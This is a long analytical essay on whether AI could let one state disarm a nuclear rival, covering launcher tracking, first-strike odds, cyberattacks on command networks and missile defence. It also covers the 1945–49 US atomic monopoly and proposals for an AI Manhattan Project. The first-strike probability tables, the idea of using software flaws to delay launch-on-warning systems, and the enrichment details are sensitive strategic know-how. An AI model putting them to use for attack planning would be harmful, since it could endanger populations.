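AI is better suited to finding launchers on land, because satellites can see them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training a recognition program. The attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position. In most unclassified studies, it uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the launcher might be.

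The area in which a mobile launcher could be depends on how long before the warheads arrive it was last seen. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a satellite last saw it 30 minutes before the warheads arrive. It could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the delay falls to ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Pimpale expects radar satellites to supply frequent sightings in any weather, and notes that submarine-launched missiles on low, flat paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. But the defender can make the area four times as large by using launchers that drive twice as fast.

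Defenders can also use cheaper countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, parking launchers in tunnels and building decoy trucks that look and behave like launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press answer that sensors have improved greatly since then, and that drones can now continuously watch areas that satellites once photographed only at intervals.

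Missile silos don't move, so the main difficulty in destroying them is accuracy. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, according to Lieber and Press, the chance had risen to about 90 per cent, mainly because of better navigation and guidance, none of which required frontier AI models.

More accurate missiles can also use smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same silo with one-eighth of the explosive power. Small warheads that burst in the air would cause little fallout. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. His estimate is more plausible for strikes on silos than on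 moving launchers, since bombarding 140 square kilometres around each launcher would take many small warheads or some large ones.

### The odds of destroying every weapon

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of destroying each of n targets, and the outcomes are independent, meaning that the result against one target does not change the odds against the others. The attacker then destroys all n targets with probability pⁿ.

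| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 submarines | 95% | 81% | 0.2 |
| 4 submarines | 99.75% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 200 silos, two warheads each | 96% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 200 silos, three warheads each | 99.2% | 20% | 1.6 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers would still miss one on average, and would destroy all hundred only 37 per cent of the time. If it also had to destroy four submarines, with a 95 per cent chance against each, its chance of complete success would drop to 30 per cent. A surviving submarine would be far worse for the attacker than a surviving truck-mounted launcher, because it could carry as many as 200 warheads.

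The silo figures start from Press's estimate that two warheads from modern Minuteman III missiles have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo, compared with 79 per cent in 1985. This implies an 80 per cent chance for each warhead, so a third would raise the total to 99.2 per cent. In the past, planners assigned no more than two warheads to each silo because one explosion might wreck the next warhead to arrive. Press says better accuracy has greatly reduced that risk, allowing a kind of attack on large groups of silos that had not been possible since the 1950s.

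The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose all hundred launchers get their orders through one radio network, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of silencing it for long enough. If that fails, the attacker still has its 37 per cent chance of destroying the launchers one by one. Its overall chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94 per cent, which is more than double the original 37 per cent without any improvement in tracking.

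An attacker that uses one AI program to find every submarine also has a shared weakness, because a decoy that fools the program once may fool it every time. With even a 5 per cent chance of such an error, the attacker cannot be more than 95 per cent sure of success, however well the program does against real submarines in trials. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, and stake the country on the result.

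### Breaking the chain of command

An attacker might target the command network because doing so could disable many weapons at once. The American network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, bunkers and airborne command posts. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that attackers could use software flaws to confuse or delay the defenders. He cites the skill of Mythos, an Anthropic model, at finding such flaws. Even a short delay might give an attacker time to find the remaining launchers.

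Nuclear states try to avoid depending on any one system by using several networks with different software and some equipment that is not digital. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive even a direct nuclear hit. Malware would have to stay undetected in the network until the day of the attack, and its discovery could itself start a crisis. The attacker would also have to test the malware on a replica built from whatever it knew about the network, which is one of the rival's most closely guarded secrets.

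Silencing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Such arrangements would make silencing the radio network much less useful in the example of the hundred launchers.

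### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike. It has to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within about half an hour. If one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the defence stopped each with 99 per cent probability, it would stop all of them only 13 per cent of the time, and on average two would get through.

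Press reports that gallium nitride semiconductors have made new American naval radars 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships could protect an area as large as the United States. However, a radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its sensitivity, so this improvement alone would multiply the range by about 2.4. AI could help predict flight paths and recognise decoys, but rivals would try to mislead it by staging false displays in their missile tests. Decoys also usually cost much less than interceptors.

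Pimpale's case depends on cheaper military hardware. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making it about tenfold by the mid-2030s. At present, he reasons, an attacker might spend $1 million on another missile and force the defender to spend $10 million on an interceptor. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage, and a country could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. But that example requires a hundredfold cut in cost, and the tenfold cut he expects would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

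Even the tenfold saving is doubtful on Pimpale's own evidence. He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, administration and sales make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To save more, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets. Pimpale argues that it could, since much of that money pays for engineers, and components such as star trackers cost far more than their materials. Still, Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles would likely cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it would not stop Russia's.

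Russia is already developing weapons to get around missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take indirect routes to avoid radar. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) treats the missile partly as a hedge against future defences. The paper adds that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon.

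### How much vulnerability matters

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Lieber and Press expect powerful countries to keep arsenals that can survive an attack, while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle to do so. They do not claim that AI or anything else has ended nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani focus mostly on whether one major power could disarm another. Both pairs could be right if, for example, North Korea's weapons became vulnerable while Russia's did not. Carr and MacDonald, two MIT researchers, objected in a published letter that improving technology does not prove that a new era has begun, and that Lieber and Press would need much stronger evidence to show that arms racing was nearly inevitable.

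There is a deeper dispute about how complete a strike has to be. Many academics think it hardly matters whether AI could help destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a president who could limit the damage would make more believable threats. If they are right, AI could give a country more power to coerce a nuclear rival long before it could disarm one, though its leaders would have to be willing to lose some cities.

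Winter-Levy says the outcome also depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast rivals adapt. Filling the oceans with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors would take years, and rivals would notice. A sudden improvement in software that interprets existing satellite images and intercepted signals might go unnoticed, so a rival would not know that it had to move its launchers or change its codes. Of the possibilities discussed here, this comes closest to what the dominance doctrine needs, because it doesn't require building factories.

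To disarm a nuclear rival, AI would still have to work against deception. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, recounts the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that is hiding by acting as a "fog of war machine". Geist also thinks some of the tracking problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy is unsure about this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's similar view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

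### What frightened states do

A country that fears for its arsenal can build more weapons. If an attacker destroys each launcher with 99 per cent probability, doubling the number of launchers from 100 to 200 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent. China is building up its forces, though not necessarily for this reason. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its arsenal to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Pimpale warns that building more weapons may not work for long against a country with much better AI, which might be able to neutralise each new missile for less than it cost to build.

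Launch on warning is quicker to adopt. A country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands, so the attacker hits empty silos. The danger is a false alarm. A government that expects to lose more of its arsenal by waiting may decide to fire on weaker evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI-aided tracking would push nuclear states toward launch on warning and force them to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

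Some strategists would go further and automate the response to an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an American "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that stealthy and hypersonic weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Few scholars agree. Automatic retaliation makes an attack on the leadership pointless, but it also removes the people who might question a mistaken warning. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it.

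Less dramatic precautions are risky too. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Submarines that send fewer signals are harder to find but also harder to recall. If leaders give junior officers the authority to launch, in case an attack cuts communications, more people can start a war by mistake. Russia could launch Burevestnik missiles early in a crisis to keep them safe, but its rivals might think it was preparing to attack.

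All this could happen even if AI never made a disarming strike possible, because governments would be reacting to what they thought a rival could do, now or soon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore want officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, and to check nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit. They also favour arms control talks. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would accept limits on its satellites or interceptors, since only the country behind would gain. But the leader would be the main target if a frightened rival fired on a false alarm, which gives it a reason to negotiate.

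## The atomic bomb: mobilised science and a four-year monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No other modern state has had such a lead over all its rivals in such a destructive weapon, so these four years are the best historical evidence on whether a lead can be decisive. The Manhattan Project is also the usual model for mobilising a country's scientists, though the wartime radar programme offers a different one.

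### From a warning to a weapon

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists soon realised that each split could release neutrons that would split more atoms, and that a fast enough chain reaction would be a bomb. According to NIST's *World War II Research*, a small group of foreign-born scientists in America, with Niels Bohr as their spokesman, wanted the Allied countries to restrict what they published on the subject. In 1939, at the urging of Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium, but it had little money.

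The larger effort began in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, took Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later, the resulting committee became part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, explain how it moved so quickly. OSRD hired universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. It could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. The contract set a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. By October 1941, OSRD's work had involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists. Its annual budget rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years. Gross and Sampat warn that much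 of the history comes from the people who ran the agency and had their own reasons to praise it.

At first, fission was a minor part of this work, and Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether it had any military use. In October 1941, after encouraging results in America and Britain, Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb looked feasible but that the evidence came only from the laboratory. Roosevelt told him to proceed.

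The hardest part was making the explosive material. Only uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, was suitable for a bomb. It is chemically almost identical to the far more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two using a difference in mass of little more than 1 per cent. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. At best, each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43 per cent, so reaching 90 per cent purity takes about 1,700 passes. Another method used magnets, which bend the path of lighter atoms more sharply, and a third used centrifuges. A nuclear reactor avoided the need for this separation, because it turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract and that also works in a bomb. One of the two reactor designs used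 graphite and the other used heavy water.

In May 1942 nobody knew which of these five routes would work on a large scale. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before proving any. This was sure to waste money, but trying the routes one at a time might have taken years longer. The first reactor started up in Chicago that December, and at its initial output it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the spring of 1943 the project had abandoned the centrifuge, and it soon gave up on heavy water too.

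On 1 May 1943, OSRD handed its fission contracts, worth $19 million, to the Army's Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production organisation and brought in companies to run the plants. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By 1945 the rival methods of separating uranium were working in series. A small plant that used heat supplied the diffusion plant, which supplied the magnets.

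Most of the money went on these plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, with 63 per cent going to Oak Ridge, 21 per cent to Hanford and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a total of $2.2 billion to 1946, compared with an early estimate of about $148 million to 1944. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of GDP. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the same share today would be about $122 billion. Monthly accounts show $939 million of spending in 1944 and $281 million in 1946, so the Congressional Research Service must be mistaken in dating the peak to 1946.

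Those accounts appear in a reader's comment on an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project before the end of the war. The total far exceeds the peak because construction workers kept leaving, at about 17 per cent a month at Oak Ridge and 20 per cent at Hanford. Still, the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

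Few of those workers knew what they were making. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about it.

In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would not work in its simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another. The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it successfully on 16 July 1945. In August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the project, but Germany had already surrendered. It had never been close to building a bomb, as Preston (2017) notes, but Allied intelligence had been too fragmentary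 to show this.

### The radar programme at MIT

Radar sends out short radio pulses and times their echoes. For an antenna of a given size, shorter waves give a sharper beam. Early American sets used waves about a metre and a half long, so a precise set needed an antenna too big for an aircraft. In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. It produced powerful waves 10 centimetres long, so an antenna could be fifteen times smaller and just as precise.

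OSRD's parent committee set up a laboratory at MIT to exploit the device, and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Work began in November 1940 with about twenty scientists. *Radar*, an official wartime report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, says the laboratory picked up its first echoes in January 1941 and tested a set in an aircraft in March. In June the Navy ordered production of a ship's radar based on the laboratory's work. The laboratory grew to almost 4,000 people and created more than 100 different systems. According to MIT News, it designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war.

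The laboratory's scientists had expected to hand prototypes to manufacturers and move on. Instead, companies began sending engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and the laboratory's researchers followed it through to production. OSRD also learned to send scientists into the field with new equipment, because soldiers who tested it alone often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. The Manhattan Project had far fewer users. According to Brookings, the Army Air Forces began a programme in September 1943 that modified 46 B-29 bombers for the project and trained one unit, the 509th Composite Group, which later dropped the bombs.

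By July 1945, American factories had delivered about $2.7 billion worth of radar, more than the cost of the bomb, but armed forces had been slow to see everything radar could do. The Joint Board report attributes this to the Battle of Britain in 1940, when radar guided British fighters so successfully that people came to think of it as a tool for static defence. By January 1943, American industry had delivered no radar meant mainly for attack, apart from some sets for ships' guns and for hunting submarines.

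Radar didn't give the United States a monopoly, because Britain, France and Germany had also developed it independently in the 1930s. By the middle of the war, each side was working hard to jam the other's sets, and a separate OSRD laboratory at Harvard had about 800 people working almost entirely on jamming. The Allies stayed ahead by continually improving their equipment. Gross and Sampat think that OSRD, with its dozens of programmes, is often a better model for a crisis than the Manhattan Project, particularly if the crisis raises many problems at once.

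### How many bombs the monopoly held

The American arsenal was tiny at first. The Department of Energy (1993) published figures for it, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP, adds the Soviet numbers.

| Year | US bombs (Department of Energy) | US bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
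| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The two American series may not conflict. If the lower one gives mid-year totals and the higher one year-end totals, they form one smooth series from 1946, in which the arsenal grows by about 65 bombs every six months from late 1948.

Both sets of figures overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In early 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, each bomb weighed more than five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to put it together. Until 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry one, and they would have needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet cities. Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog, reports that about a month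 after Hiroshima, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two.

The United States did not begin mass-producing atomic bombs until March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, five months before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That May, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed the current war plan, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attacks would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but that by themselves they would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

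Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the arsenal was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Joseph Stalin may have known more about the arsenal's size than most senators did, because one of his spies at Los Alamos had reported how fast the Americans were making uranium-235 and plutonium.

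### Eastern Europe and Berlin

President Truman expected the monopoly to give the United States a great advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. His Secretary of State, James Byrnes, hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at the Allied foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and was as stubborn as ever, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next three years, Soviet-backed communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

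The United States also tried to bargain with the bomb. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all atomic resources, eventually including the American arsenal. The Soviet government objected to the plan's inspections and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the talks ended without an agreement.

In June 1948, Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. The same type had bombed Hiroshima, but none of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Truman didn't threaten to use the bomb or try to force the roads open. Western aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

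The monopoly did not stop Stalin from consolidating his hold on Eastern Europe or putting pressure on Berlin, but it may have stopped him from doing more. Soviet forces never shot down the planes supplying Berlin, and they did not invade Western Europe, where they would have met little resistance on the ground. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. Battle (2026) points out in *Atomic Cowboys* that the Soviet Union was in the middle of a massive reconstruction, while the United States had come out of the war relatively unscathed. It is therefore hard to know whether Stalin would have behaved differently if the bomb had not existed.

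### The case for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. They reasoned that if the Soviet Union was going to get the bomb anyway, a war in 1948 would be far less terrible than one in 1958, when both sides would have nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at times for a milder version, in which the West would threaten war to make Stalin accept international control. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal.

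The moral objection was probably sincere, but the plan also had serious practical problems. The arsenal was too small to guarantee victory, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. Even after a victory, somebody would have had to occupy or at least police an enormous country to stop it from building a bomb. Many officials also thought they could contain the Soviet Union more cheaply by rebuilding the Western European economies and forming alliances.

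Some also thought there was plenty of time. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that Bush and Groves, who knew as much about the project as anyone, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to catch up, though it took only four. A government that thinks it has twenty years has little reason to start a war in the first few.

In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, NSC-68, a major government review of strategy, considered and rejected preventive war. The objections were much the same as before: many Americans would find such a war repugnant, and a surprise atomic attack would probably not force a surrender. Later that year the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week.

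### Spies and the Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets.

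Espionage was only part of the reason the Soviet Union got the bomb. Hiroshima had already shown that such a weapon was possible. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, who tested a better design of their own in 1951, and it still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project.

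That difference of only two or three years was important because the American arsenal was growing quickly. By CNDP's figures, the United States had 640 bombs in 1951 and 1,005 in 1952. Without spies, it might for a while have had several times as many bombs as in 1949 and still been the only nuclear power.

### Was the monopoly a fair test?

One reading is that the American arsenal was too small and the monopoly too short to show what a decisive lead could do. For most of the period the United States had a few dozen bombs that it could not deliver quickly, and its planners doubted that the bombs would win a war. By the time mass production began, the monopoly had five months left. A leader in AI would face the same difficulty if its new weapons needed factories, because its rival would be catching up while it was still building. On this reading, the 1940s don't show what would have happened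 if the United States had started with a thousand bombs and the aircraft to deliver them.

Others draw the stronger conclusion that even a weapon no other state has does not compel rivals. Stalin took the bomb seriously enough to give his own project the highest priority within weeks of Hiroshima. Yet he conceded very little, apparently because he did not believe that the Americans would destroy Soviet cities over Poland or access to Berlin. Having more bombs did not seem to solve that problem. In late 1950 the United States had 369 bombs to the Soviet Union's five, and China, which had none, still sent its army into Korea and drove American forces out of the north. But that case is also hard to interpret, since China had a nuclear-armed ally and American planners wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe.

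Both readings have some merit, partly because they answer different questions. The monopoly is good evidence that a state can't expect obedience just because it has a weapon nobody else has, especially if rivals doubt that the state will use it. It is much weaker evidence about a lead that would let a state disarm its rival quickly with few deaths, because the United States never had that option.

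### Conditions that made the project possible

The Manhattan Project had one goal, a working bomb, and one customer, the American government, so it didn't have to make a profit or please consumers. The Congressional Research Service contrasts it with American energy research since the 1970s, which has had to pursue clean, affordable and reliable energy at once and produce something that companies would sell.

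The basic physics was also known before the large spending began. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Once the war had started, scientists had to use what they already knew. By the end of 1942 the project's leaders knew that a chain reaction worked, and most of what remained was engineering on an enormous scale, though there were still nasty surprises, such as the trouble with plutonium in 1944.

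The bomb was easier to control than radar because it needed a scarce material. Any country with a decent electronics industry could build radar sets, but a bomb required huge plants that a government could own and guard. Groves also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. He expected the monopoly to last so long partly because he was confident that the Soviet Union lacked such ore, but Soviet miners found plenty in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

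Finally, the work was a state monopoly. Companies ran the plants, but the government paid for and owned them. OSRD had let its early fission contractors keep the rights to their inventions, then changed the terms once it became clear that the research might lead to a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which McMahon wrote, gave a civilian commission control over nuclear weapons and tightly limited the sharing of information about them. It shut out even Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. By the time the Act passed, Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb.

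## The Genesis Mission and proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Some American writers and officials want the United States to build advanced AI the way it built the atomic bomb, with public money and under government direction. No such project existed by late 2026. The closest was the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up research. Private companies still owned the best models. One of these companies, Anthropic, spent much of the year in court against the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the War Department) over how the armed forces could use its technology.

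### Who would centralise what

Aschenbrenner describes the most ambitious version in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay. He expected the American government to take charge of the effort in about 2027 or 2028, once officials understood how powerful the next models would be. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would help gather the chips and electricity for an enormous computing cluster. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being nationalised outright. He also thought that only a government could keep the models safe from Chinese intelligence, and that superintelligence would be too dangerous to leave to a chief executive who answers to no chain of command.

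The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national project its top recommendation in November 2024 because of competition with China. Berg and Ho quote the commission as calling for a programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give their supplies top priority. This would have centralised the funding and the supply chain but not the research.

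*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is mostly about security. The brothers interviewed people from AI laboratories, data centres, intelligence agencies and special forces. They warned that data centres depend on Chinese components, and that an attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could disable a $2 billion site for six months or more. They argued that a national project would need secure sites, vetted staff and government oversight from the start, because protection is much harder to add to a finished data centre. They also wanted checks on whoever controlled any superintelligence it produced.

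*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues against an AI Manhattan Project and predicts that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance. The original Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of the world until Hiroshima, but a giant computing cluster would be easy to see. Better guards would help protect it from spies and saboteurs, but probably not from missiles.

### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

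Berg and Ho of the research institute Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a national project could afford. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today, twice the Manhattan Project's $122 billion.

About 80 per cent of the money would buy hardware. A dollar spent on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they assume this improves by 30 per cent a year. Three years of spending would therefore buy this much peak speed:

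0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

Training runs rarely reach the peak, so Berg and Ho count only 40 per cent of it. They then double the result, because chips work twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives

1.7 × 10²² × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The arithmetic is right, but Berg and Ho overstate the comparison with GPT-4. They put GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and call the new run about 10,000 times larger, when it is about 5,700 times larger. The 10,000 figure fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ instead. Their second method pools the Nvidia hardware that American companies were likely to own anyway, equivalent to 27 million H100s. They estimate that these chips would deliver 3 × 10²⁹ operations, but under the first method's assumptions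 they would deliver only about 1.9 × 10²⁹. At the Manhattan Project's level of spending, the first method gives 6 × 10²⁸ operations, or about 2,800 times GPT-4's training.

These discrepancies matter less than they seem to. If the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. Berg and Ho mainly concluded that a national project could bring forward the growth of compute by about two years, so that a scale otherwise expected around the end of the decade would be reached by the end of 2027. But they wrote that in July 2025, and a project that started now would have little more than a year to meet the same deadline.

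Electricity is a harder constraint than money. Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. That estimate assumes 40 per cent utilisation and hardware that becomes 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At full load, the same number of H100s in today's servers would need about 38 gigawatts. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could avoid this delay by concentrating new gas plants in one place, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

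A war over Taiwan might prompt an AI Manhattan Project, but it would also cut off most of the chips the project needed. A developer also can't jump straight to a model thousands of times larger, because it first has to run a series of smaller experiments to find out what will go wrong. Extra compute can shorten that series only so far.

### What companies already spend

States are no longer the only ones able to raise this much money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four firms planned to invest about $725 billion that year. As a share of the economy, that is six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times Apollo's. If the whole sum went into AI hardware under Berg and Ho's assumptions and at their starting price, it would buy enough to perform about 9 × 10²⁸ operations in a 100-day run, three-quarters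 of what they expected from three years of Apollo-scale spending.

The total is divided among four competitors and includes data centres abroad and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the AI hardware will serve customers instead of training models. Berg and Ho calculate that putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, without buying more chips, and would bring progress forward by about a year. A state could therefore gain a lot by pooling hardware, but it would have to take that hardware from businesses that were using it and would lose whatever competition between the companies contributes.

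A state can also offer things that the companies cannot easily buy. It can vet researchers, run counterintelligence and guard a site against attack, though the Manhattan Project's security failed to detect Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. It can override local objections to power plants. It also holds classified data, such as the results of decades of nuclear weapons work, which no company may use to train a commercial model.

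A state's most important contribution to the balance of power may be directing computing power toward military research. A company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to devote a tenth of its compute to undersea sensing or missile defence, but a government might do so. If AI can speed up weapons science tenfold, a country will benefit only if it uses enough of its computers for that work, and $725 billion of private investment is not evidence that the United States has done so.

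### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, runs it.

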